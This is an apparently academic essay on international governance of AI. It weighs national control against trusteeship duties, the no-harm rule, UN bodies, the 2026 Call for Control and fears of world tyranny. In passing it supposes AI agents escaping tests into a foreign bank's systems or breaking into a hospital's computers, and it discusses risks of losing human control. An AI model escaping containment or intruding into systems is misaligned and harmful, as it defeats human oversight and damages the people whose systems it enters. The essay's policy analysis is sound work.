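A shopkeeper in Kenya has no vote in Washington or Beijing. National control might still serve her if every government had to consider foreigners like her when making decisions about AI, or if governments made some of those decisions together. Both ideas leave states in charge of the AI within their borders, so a defender of the summation claim could accept either as a repair.

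### Sovereigns as trustees

In private law, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, as when an uncle manages an orphan's inheritance. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, applies this idea to states, arguing that a government holds its powers partly on behalf of humanity and so owes foreigners' interests some weight even when no treaty requires it. He compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from other properties by rivers or deserts. Sovereignty today is more like owning a small flat in a high-rise with two hundred families, where what one family does can easily harm its neighbours.

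In *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti gives three grounds for this duty:

- People have a right to run their own lives through their own state. If foreign governments' decisions shape those lives, a right that stops at the border can't do its job.
- Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners differently from its citizens must justify the difference.
- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes everyone else an explanation.

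The first ground fits AI best. The third fits it least, because companies build models rather than finding them in nature, although one could argue that the models depend on training data written by people all over the world.

Benvenisti derives three minimal duties. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy. It must give the people affected by its policies a voice in its decisions. And it must accommodate their interests if it loses nothing by doing so, or, in a catastrophe, even if it loses something. His second and third grounds also require a state to give reasons, because it can't justify its treatment of foreigners without telling them why, though he doesn't list this as a separate duty.

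These duties bind parliaments, ministers and courts, whether or not other states observe them. A government may still put its own citizens first. Benvenisti thinks international law already contains duties like these. For example, a coastal state must let foreign ships pass through a strait between two seas, which is a small burden on the state and saves the ships a long detour.

### What the duties would have required of Washington and Beijing

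The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a good test of these duties. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) warns that their dialogue could eventually become an effort to set rules for the other 191 members of the United Nations.

To weigh foreigners' interests, the negotiators would have had to ask who in other countries an incident could hurt. For example, an AI agent that escapes from a test in the United States may end up in a Brazilian bank's computer systems.

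The two governments could have given foreigners a voice by inviting comments on the definition of an incident before settling it. American agencies accept written comments from anyone, including foreigners, on many of their rules. The Biden administration accepted such comments on its three-tier chip rule, though only after issuing it. The two governments would also have had to publish the definition and explain why they had excluded other countries.

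The duty to accommodate foreigners when a state loses nothing by doing so would have made the most difference. If an American official already has a report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, the United States loses almost nothing by forwarding it to Kenya. In a catastrophe, the United States would have to warn Kenya even if the warning revealed a weakness in American systems.

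But the two governments could have listened to everyone and still kept others out of the channel. When reporters asked Trump about working more closely with China on AI, he said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times. He could likewise say that warning third countries would reduce the United States' lead. Under Benvenisti's scheme, the state that owes the duty is also the first to judge whether it can meet that duty without loss to itself.

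Governments that carried out these duties honestly would reduce three of the four failures of the sum. They would pay more attention to harm abroad, and they would give outsiders a hearing on decisions that bind them. Stateless people would get a hearing too, because states owe these duties to individuals as well as to other governments. The duties would do much less for people whose own governments don't answer to them, such as Saudi citizens, who could end up with a better claim to a hearing in Washington than in Riyadh.

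### The rule against harming other countries

States already have a narrower legal duty, known as the no-harm rule. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it made Canada responsible for controlling the smelter.

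A state must exercise due diligence. It has to make a serious effort to prevent significant harm, but it doesn't have to succeed, just as a doctor who treats a patient carefully has done her duty even if the patient dies. The effort required depends on how likely and serious the harm is, and on what the state can do about it.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the rule to the climate in an advisory opinion of July 2025. The judges all agreed that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and cooperate in good faith, according to UNRIC's *Climate* (2025). Winzer and Adolph (2025), in *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice*, call the standard of due diligence stringent and note that it includes regulating private actors. The court included in its inquiry what private actors do within a state's "jurisdiction or effective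 control". This matters for AI because companies build almost all frontier models.

If the same rule covered AI, then before country A's developer published a powerful model, A's government would have to assess the risk to people in B and C, make the developer test the model, and warn B and C about any dangers. If it did all this competently and criminals still used the model to defraud people in B, it would not have broken any rule.

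#### The Court's use of "trustees of humanity"

The phrase "trustees of humanity" appears in the Court's discussion of intergenerational equity, the idea that people alive now should treat later generations fairly. The trustees there are present generations, whose task is to pass on decent living conditions, whereas Benvenisti's are governments, and he is most concerned with foreigners alive today.

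Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, still sees a striking convergence. He argues that the opinion rejects a purely domestic view of what states are responsible for and requires them to take others into account. He also thinks his theory can answer when states' duties on greenhouse gases began, a question the judges left open.

He is right that the opinion is compatible with his theory, since a state can't prevent harm abroad without considering people abroad. But the opinion supports the theory only modestly, because the Court derived the duties from treaties and customary law, and someone who rejects trusteeship could accept all of those duties.

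#### Four obstacles for AI

The climate opinion is about the environment, and states disagree about whether a similar duty covers harm done through computers. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence.

A state may also not know about the danger. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania watched that coast closely, must have known about them, and had warned nobody. The American government doesn't closely monitor AI companies' internal tests, so in a case like the Medicare breach it could truthfully say that it hadn't known. Due diligence covers such cases only if it requires states to look for dangers, for example by making companies report incidents.

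Causation is harder to prove for harm involving AI than it was in the Trail Smelter arbitration. If a criminal in one country uses a model from another to rob someone in a third, several people and governments could have prevented the crime. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice left questions of causation to be settled case by case, and it didn't decide whether any particular state had broken its climate obligations.

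Finally, victims may have nowhere to bring a claim. JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) notes that the opinion isn't legally binding. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. Individuals can bring international claims only under a treaty that allows it.

The no-harm rule directly addresses cross-border externalities. It also limits what the leading AI states may release, but it does little about their power to withhold AI, because a country that refuses to sell a model doesn't normally cause harm in the legal sense. The rule doesn't address the other two failures. B could bring a claim over fraud against its stateless residents, but B's government would decide whether to do so.

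### A trustee that nobody can dismiss

Trusteeship has often served as an excuse for conquest. In the eighteenth century the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that the earth belongs to mankind in general. He concluded that crowded Europeans could lawfully settle land that he thought its inhabitants neither needed nor constantly used. The powers that met in Berlin in 1885 to resolve their claims in Africa declared their concern for the "moral and material well-being" of its peoples. After the First World War, the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to countries such as Britain and France, supposedly to govern until the inhabitants could govern themselves. Cakim (2023) examines how people pictured the governing countries as parents and the inhabitants as children.

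According to the *Introduction* to a 2015 journal issue on trusteeship, the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice traced how the argument shifted. The idea of fellowship between peoples came to justify a right to trade, and then war against peoples who refused. Protecting people came to mean ruling them to save them from their own "barbarity". A leading AI state could similarly argue that nobody else is responsible enough to have frontier models, and present its monopoly as a service to humanity.

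Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, accepts this history and keeps the word partly because its bad past reminds people to watch for abuse. "We should not trust our trustees," he writes, and for that reason they owe us an account of what they do. The duties he proposes require a state to hear foreigners when making its own decisions, but give it no right to interfere abroad. This answers the fear of conquest well, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of domination because it leaves open who will check whether the state has listened.

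#### McCrudden's doubts

In a 2013 piece in *AJIL Symposium*, McCrudden agreed that states have moral duties beyond their borders but criticised Benvenisti's theory. He objected that Benvenisti doesn't explain why people have equal moral worth, which makes it hard to tell what follows from that equality. He also found no historical evidence that humanity ever authorised states to hold territory on its behalf.

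These objections weaken the reasons given for these duties more than the duties themselves. People who disagree about why human beings matter can still agree that harming strangers needs a justification. The history affects only the third of Benvenisti's grounds.

McCrudden's other doubts are more serious for AI. He argues that the duties are far from minimal, because they apply to every decision that might harm anyone outside the state. Almost any AI law fits that description. The duties would be manageable only if they were limited to significant interests, as the all-affected principle is.

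He also points out that the duties apply equally to all states, so Haiti would owe them to Americans just as the United States would owe them to Haitians. If Kenya drafts a strict AI law, American developers are foreigners with a stake in it and can send lawyers to Nairobi, but a Haitian nurse whose hospital depends on an American model can't send anyone to Washington. A duty to hear foreigners might therefore give the most help to those whom governments already hear. Benvenisti wants to strengthen ordinary people's voices against powerful companies and foreign states, so he could reply that a government should make more effort to hear from people who lack lobbyists. But that requires money and staff, and Haiti has less of both than the United States.

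#### Indigenous peoples and their trustees

Many Indigenous peoples have lived under self-appointed trustees for generations. The legal scholars Evan Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman, whose article the *Introduction* also summarises, look for a better model in the rulings of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which require states to consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that affect their lands. In one case, Ecuador let an oil company explore the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, and the company buried explosives there for seismic tests. The court ruled in 2012 that Ecuador should have consulted the Sarayaku first.

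This is close to Benvenisti's duty to give people a voice, with a court to enforce it. But the court could rule only because Ecuador had accepted its authority, which the United States has never done. A right to be consulted is also weaker than a right to refuse, and the court has required consent only for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory.

American law provides a more literal example. The US government manages money from land that it holds in trust for individual Native Americans. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued because officials couldn't account for the money. The government agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement in 2009. The owners of the money couldn't dismiss their trustee. They could sue it in an American court, but reaching a settlement took 13 years.

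Foreigners who want the American or Chinese government to account for a decision about AI have no vote and, in most cases, no court they can go to. McCrudden notes that they couldn't enforce the duties Benvenisti says states owe them in their own courts or at the international level, though the duties might carry some weight in the courts of the state that made the decision. A government still dominates foreigners if it listens to them only when it chooses. Benvenisti agrees that trusteeship needs mechanisms to monitor the trustees, but states would have to agree to create those mechanisms.

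### What the United Nations has set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and don't represent their governments. They review existing research and publish a yearly report, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military AI.

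The General Assembly appointed the Panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that on 21 September the UN released the Panel's first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks of losing human control. The Panel has also concluded that the attack on Hugging Face exposed an "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune. But the Panel can't make a company hand over its test results, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, could only encourage experts at AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it.

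Shared evidence can still prevent mistakes. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, ten states deciding separately had a 40 percent chance of a mistaken release. If the Panel's reports cut each state's chance of error from 5 percent to 2 percent, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 18 percent. But the reports can't stop a government that understands the risk and accepts it because most of the harm will fall on other countries.

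The Global Dialogue is an annual two-day meeting open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It takes no binding votes, and its co-chairs write a summary of what people said. Outsiders can therefore use it to complain about the leading states' decisions, but it gives them no power over those decisions. Unaccountable governments choose their own delegates. Stateless people may find an organisation to speak for them, but Taiwan's government has no seat.

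#### The countries outside other initiatives

The Dialogue's main advantage is that every UN member can join. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI compared seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

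By this measure, 61 percent of the UN's members were outside. The figure counts every government equally, so it doesn't show how many people were left out or how much influence a seat provides. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the same UN report and finds that only a few states participate continuously in the most important initiatives. He adds that companies and campaigners attend many of the initiatives' meetings, but states still make the decisions.

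The UN bodies have brought the 118 countries into the discussion, but the forum has almost no power. A newer initiative seeks more power but has so far attracted few of those countries.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They make three requests:

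- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

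Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that he signed because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The institution could supply much of what the hypothetical countries A, B and C lacked. When A's developer was about to publish its model, B and C could have proposed a delay at a meeting, and inspectors could have checked that A kept its promise. But the statement asks governments only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency, defines no thresholds and binds nobody. The statement also doesn't say whether the institution would take votes, or what would happen to a state that ignored one.

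#### Who signed

Neither the United States nor China signed, and Britain and France weren't among the first 20 signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries by the next day. The original 20 have about 490 million people, or 6 percent of humanity. Counting the whole EU raises this to about 9 percent. Only two of the 20, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, appear to have been among the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives.

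Britain has since moved a little closer by agreeing in November to deepen its cooperation with Norway on AI, including international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The two leading states present different obstacles to an agreement. Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a global framework based on consensus, but under strict consensus a single objection can block a decision, so China would keep a veto over any limit on its own developers.

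The Tribune likens the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Under the 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons, countries without such weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France kept their weapons and choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same exemptions would let the two countries with most of the frontier models choose which of their facilities it could inspect.

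#### Whether a treaty is too slow

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories have misjudged the problem, because governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes his warning that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

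Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change. Such a convention can take years to lead to binding limits. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the first binding emissions limits under it didn't take effect until 2005. The ozone treaties were much faster, with a framework in 1985 and binding limits in force by 1989.

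Enforcing existing law would reduce cross-border harm quickly because so many developers are American or sell to Europeans. But American and European officials would decide whether to enforce it, and they could stop whenever their own voters lost interest. Governments can enforce existing law and seek agreements with other states at the same time, since the EU can fine a company while its diplomats negotiate.

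An institution with real verification powers would address cross-border harm and give other countries some influence over the leading states. It would do much less about governments that don't answer to their people, or about the exclusion of people without a state. An unaccountable government can still bind its people to a treaty, and the statement's signatories include ministers from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The statement calls for fair access to expertise for countries in all regions, but does not mention stateless people.

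### Building models together

Countries that can't get the leaders in AI to sign an agreement could try to depend on them less. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that what it calls AI bridge powers, in Europe and elsewhere, pool their computing power and build their own frontier models. It estimates that they could probably gather enough computing power within a few years, though keeping up with the leaders would probably need much more investment. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

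Such a project would protect its members against a sudden loss of access like the one in June 2026. It would do nothing for countries that couldn't afford to join, and it could make cross-border harm worse. In the ten-state example, a third leader adds to every outsider's losses, and all three leaders still gain too much to stop. The partners could avoid adding to the harm by agreeing in advance on what they would refuse to build or publish, and by giving outside countries a say in those limits.

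## The case for leaving control with separate states

Some defenders of national control don't think it needs repair. On 23 September 2026, two days after Norway and Finland launched their call, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that Americans' representatives would regulate AI on their behalf. "You should do the same for your people," he added, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. If every government could follow this advice fully, the world would meet the summation claim's condition.

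### What Washington and Beijing want

Kratsios told the Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said such a future depended on nations that adopt the technology, companies that build it responsibly, and people who refuse to let fear rule them. He also wanted each country to have "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity".

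The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that, in New Delhi in February, Kratsios defined sovereignty as a country having its own "best-in-class technology" and using it to help its people. He advised countries not to aim for full self-sufficiency, and said they could build on American technology while keeping their sensitive data at home. Four months later, his government cut off foreigners' access to two of the best American models.

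The United States objects to a common authority over AI but accepts some cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

At the same Council meeting, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, also said that every country should be free to choose AI products according to its own needs and the market, The Irish Times reported. But he called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and accused certain major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

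In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government likewise both asked suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to and supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026, China's UN mission presented President Xi's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization to representatives of more than 70 states and international organisations, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. China is therefore much friendlier to international bodies than the United States is. But because consensus would give it a veto, Beijing would keep the final say over Chinese developers, as Washington would over American ones.

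Both governments benefit from the arrangement they recommend, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them. They can fairly point out that the main alternative to national control at present is control by companies. Hendrix's (2026) *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned in September of a transfer of power from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". Even OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" shouldn't make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. If the US government took more of these decisions away from the labs, Americans would gain influence, because they can vote out a president but not a chief executive, while Kenyans would not,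 because they can vote out neither.

### Keeping humans in charge

If the aim is only to keep humans rather than machines in charge, separate states may be enough. Separation can even be safer. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries. China largely escaped because few organisations there used the company's software. If one world authority ran the same AI system everywhere, a single fault could affect every country at once, and nobody would have a working alternative.

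For control by separate states to work, every state with dangerous AI systems must notice when a system acts outside its instructions and be able to stop it before copies spread abroad. Governments must warn each other when they fail. They must also refuse to hand AI any decisions they can't take back, even if a rival does so and gains an advantage.

Keeping humans in charge, like keeping a dangerous model from thieves, is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends most on the least careful state. Suppose ten states have dangerous systems. Nine of them each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing control of one, the tenth has a 5 percent chance, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one loss of control within ten years is about 45 percent. Making the nine careful states perfect would lower it only to 40 percent, while making the tenth as careful as the others would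 lower it to below 10 percent.

A world authority would not automatically lower the risk. If it ran the same ten sites with the same staff and methods, the chance of failure would still be 45 percent. Raising the worst site to a common minimum standard would lower that chance, and states can agree to do this while each keeps charge of its own systems. Rivals who disagree about almost everything else can share this aim because it is narrow. Xi said in Washington in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

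Defenders of separate national control are right that keeping humans in charge doesn't require a world government. But it does require more than each state controlling its own systems, unless every state happens to be competent and careful. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

### Whether there is a people of the world

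A more philosophical defence is that humanity as a whole can't exercise control, because there is no global demos. David Miller argues that democracy depends on trust. People who lose a vote accept the result partly because they expect the winners to do the same when they lose, and they compromise more readily with people whose basic values they share. Miller thinks this trust often exists among citizens of one nation but not across the world's population.

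Will Kymlicka writes that "democratic politics is politics in the vernacular," meaning that most people are comfortable arguing about politics only in their own language. An international debate in English favours officials, academics and businesspeople. A farmer in Vietnam might have strong views on whether a company should publish a powerful model, but she couldn't follow or join the debate. Machine translation may weaken this objection, but it does little about trust, since people can understand each other perfectly and still expect to be cheated.

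People often summarise these doubts in the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy". In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy*, Valentini distinguishes four arguments behind it and asks whether any of them shows that global democracy isn't worth pursuing. She thinks an ideal is worth pursuing if it would be good to achieve, there is reason to hope that people can at least approach it, and getting there wouldn't do too much damage. She doesn't demand proof that it is possible. When slavery was a dominant practice, nobody could have shown exactly how to abolish it, but abolition was still worth pursuing.

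#### That global democracy is undesirable

Some sceptics deny that any decisions apply to everyone, which would mean that nobody needs a global vote. Valentini replies with Abizadeh's example of border controls, and adds that international rules on contracts and investment help determine who owns what worldwide. Trade, finance and climate change also affect nearly everyone.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that people's stakes in these matters are too unequal for equal votes to be fair. Rising seas, for example, threaten the Maldives far more than Britain. Valentini, like Fung and Gray, would let influence vary with people's stakes, so she sees no reason to leave anyone out. She admits that people will disagree about who has the most at stake, but thinks some cases are clear enough to start with.

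It will be clear less often with AI than with climate change who has more at stake. A translator in Cairo might lose her job to a new model that also helps her daughter's doctor and exposes both mother and daughter to fraud. It would be hard to say whether they had more at stake than a programmer in California, but they obviously have something at stake, and Valentini needs only that to defeat the claim that a global say would be undesirable.

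#### That it is infeasible now

Valentini accepts this argument. She imagines a democratic world climate body that votes to make the biggest polluters take in people from countries about to go under water. The United States would have to admit millions of refugees. Such a vote is almost unthinkable today, and if it passed, the United States would probably refuse to comply. She concludes that even a body with authority over a single issue wouldn't function as a democracy under present conditions.

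Her example is very demanding, since the vote would impose an enormous burden on an unwilling superpower. A body that circulated reports of AI incidents would need much less trust. But a vote to delete an American company's most profitable model would probably fail in the same way as the vote on refugees.

#### That it will always be infeasible

Other sceptics argue that people can't feel enough solidarity with billions of strangers. Valentini doubts that democracy needs much solidarity, because citizens of large countries are mostly strangers to one another too. Solidarity can also cross borders. She suggests that a Spaniard who lost his job in the financial crisis may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a rich Spanish banker.

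She argues that a demos needs some common principles but not complete agreement, so deep disagreement among the world's people need not prevent them from forming one. Canada and India have remained democratic despite great differences of language and religion. She acknowledges that both are far smaller than the world. Both also already had a common government to hold them together.

A third worry is that voters could never keep up with world politics. Valentini notes that most voters already rely on parties to make sense of national politics, and that global parties could do the same for world politics. Members of the European Parliament have for some time voted by party rather than by nationality.

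#### That the way there would be too costly

Valentini constructs the fourth argument herself from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a people forms only by uniting against a tyrant, a global people would first need a global tyrant, and that would be far too great a harm to justify it. She replies that a global people could form in other ways. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that communities able to do each other serious violence have repeatedly joined under a common government for safety, and nuclear weapons give the whole world a similar motive.

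Sceptics can defend national control for now without refuting Valentini's good case for working towards global democracy, because governments have to decide about AI models this year and she agrees that no global demos is ready to take part. She recommends building the conditions for one first, such as international law and greater openness. She also warns that some reforms would lead in the wrong direction, such as making weak states answer to institutions that rich states dominate. Creating an AI agency that could inspect data centres in Kenya but not in the United States would be one such reform.

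### The fear of a world tyranny

Defenders of separate states also argue that a common authority would be dangerous even if people wanted one. Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a world of separate states, even one always at risk of war, to a universal monarchy formed when one power absorbed the others. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

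Kant's universal monarch loses control because he can't watch his distant officials. The prospect of such a collapse is a grim comfort, but AI may remove that comfort. A government with automated surveillance could watch a village on another continent as easily as its own capital.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a totalitarian world government might last. He argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century fell or softened mainly because their leaders changed course. New leaders were often less committed than the founders, and they could see that freer countries were richer. East Germans could watch West German television, and some escaped to the West. Under a totalitarian world government, leaders and citizens would have no freer, richer country to look to, and opponents would have nowhere to flee.

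Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that his figures are guesswork. He lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if that number falls to one.

Nobody can check numbers like these, but the reason for the difference between them is sound. People under a bad government are better off if there are other governments, because some people can leave, and foreigners can shelter exiles, broadcast the news and offer a different example. This is a serious objection to any proposal for one authority to own or run all the world's AI.

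This objection is much weaker against a treaty body that sets safety standards and sends inspectors. Such a body has no army, police or territory, and it can't arrest its critics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected military and industrial sites since 1997 without becoming anything like a world government. A defender of the objection could reply that powers tend to grow, and that a body able to shut down data centres would need stronger powers than chemical inspectors have. That is a good reason to limit the body's powers in the treaty and to let members leave.

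A world tyranny can also arise from separate states without any treaty. If one country's AI became so much better than everyone else's that no other country could resist, that country's government might rule the world in practice. Anyone who takes Caplan's argument seriously therefore has a reason to want limits on the leading states as well as on world institutions.

#### Bostrom's opposite worry

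Nick Bostrom fears the reverse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from a few common materials. Governments couldn't have monitored every home, so people would probably have started destroying cities.

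Bostrom says the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". He means that states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, that there is no dependable way to solve problems between states, and that human motives are so varied that someone will usually be willing to do terrible harm. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. The remedies he considers include constant surveillance of everyone and effective global governance.

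Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he recognises that his remedies could help a tyrant. So he and Caplan agree about much of the danger on both sides and differ mainly about which danger is greater.

How much surveillance it takes to control AI depends partly on how many people can build a dangerous system. As long as training one takes an enormous data centre, governments can watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. If an equally powerful system could one day run on a home computer, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive surveillance and much more risk. An early agreement on data centres might delay that choice, so someone who fears tyranny has some reason to support it.

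### Experiments and the price of a common rule

Separate states can try different policies and learn from the results. The American judge Louis Brandeis made a similar point in 1932, when he wrote that a US state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country".

When states control AI separately, one country's rule can serve as an unplanned experiment for the others, as Italy's did in 2023. At the end of March, the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, and Italians made more use of tools for getting around the block. OpenAI added privacy options and age checks before the service returned. Other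 governments learned this without blocking anything themselves, which they could not have done if a world authority had imposed the same rule everywhere.

Peoples also want different rules for AI. Japanese law lets companies train AI on copyrighted works fairly freely, while EU law lets authors and publishers opt out of most commercial uses. Neither choice is obviously mistaken, and a single global rule would override one of them.

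A common rule made too early could also spread a mistake. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. A country with a bad rule can see that its neighbours are doing better. If all countries adopt the same bad rule, they lose that comparison and may need to renegotiate the rule to change it.

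But Brandeis required that the experiment not endanger anyone else. Italy's ban met that condition fairly well, but publishing a dangerous model would not. Even Japan's copyright law can have effects abroad, since a company there might train a model on a French novelist's books and sell the model in Canada.

#### How much spillover is too much

The economist Wallace Oates showed in 1972 that if people in different places want different things and each place's choices don't affect the others, letting each place choose is at least as good as a uniform policy. This doesn't necessarily hold when choices have effects across borders.

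Suppose countries B and C each choose how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. B's people want 2 and C's people want 8. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between its own rule and the rule it wants, plus a fraction of the same calculation for the other country's rule. The fraction measures how much foreign rules matter to people at home. If it is one third, the results are:

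| Arrangement | B's rule | C's rule | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| One rule for both | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Each moves towards the other | 3.5 | 6.5 | 18 |

Separate decisions do better than a single rule when foreign rules matter less than a third as much to a country as its own, and worse when they matter more. So it makes sense to let each country decide how AI is used in its schools, but to have a common rule on releasing models that anyone can copy.

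The third arrangement is better than the other two because B and C take account of each other while keeping different rules. Countries can coordinate without a uniform rule, though people who stress the drawbacks of coordination often have one in mind. The example leaves out the effort of negotiating, which is small for two countries and could be large for 193.

Governments are already looking for arrangements between these extremes. At talks in the summer of 2026 on protecting children from AI, advanced economies agreed to move from isolated national regulations towards a compatible framework, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wants to go further and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek one set of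 global standards for safe development.

### What people say they want

In a survey experiment published in 2024, Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli found that most people in most of the 17 countries they studied supported a world government that was democratic and limited to global issues such as climate change. The United States was the main exception. They asked people whether they would support or oppose a world government and randomly varied the description, so that some people read about a democratic one and some about one that would deal only with global issues. The results count against the assumption, sometimes made by defenders of national control, that ordinary people don't want anyone above their own government.

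The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) surveyed attitudes to AI among more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, mostly online, between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked who should regulate AI, 76 percent supported international laws and 69 percent supported regulation by national governments. People could choose both, and many evidently did, so they don't seem to see the two as rivals.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government, 53 percent the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. This gives some support to national control, because people trusted their own government most. But the United States and China have most of the world's frontier AI, so leaving control with separate states puts most of that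 AI under the two governments that people trusted least.

Surveys like these measure support in principle. No respondent had to accept a world body's decision that took away their job or a useful product, and support might fall if they did. The results still weaken the claim that people see international authority as an imposition, and they suggest that the lack of trust Miller describes is less complete than he fears.

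### Two different conclusions

Suppose two sisters inherit a farm, quarrel about every crop, and finally divide the land with a fence. The fence may be the wisest thing they ever agree on, but nobody now runs the farm as a whole. If water from the upper field ruins the lower one, the family's control of all the land doesn't help the sister who owns the lower field.

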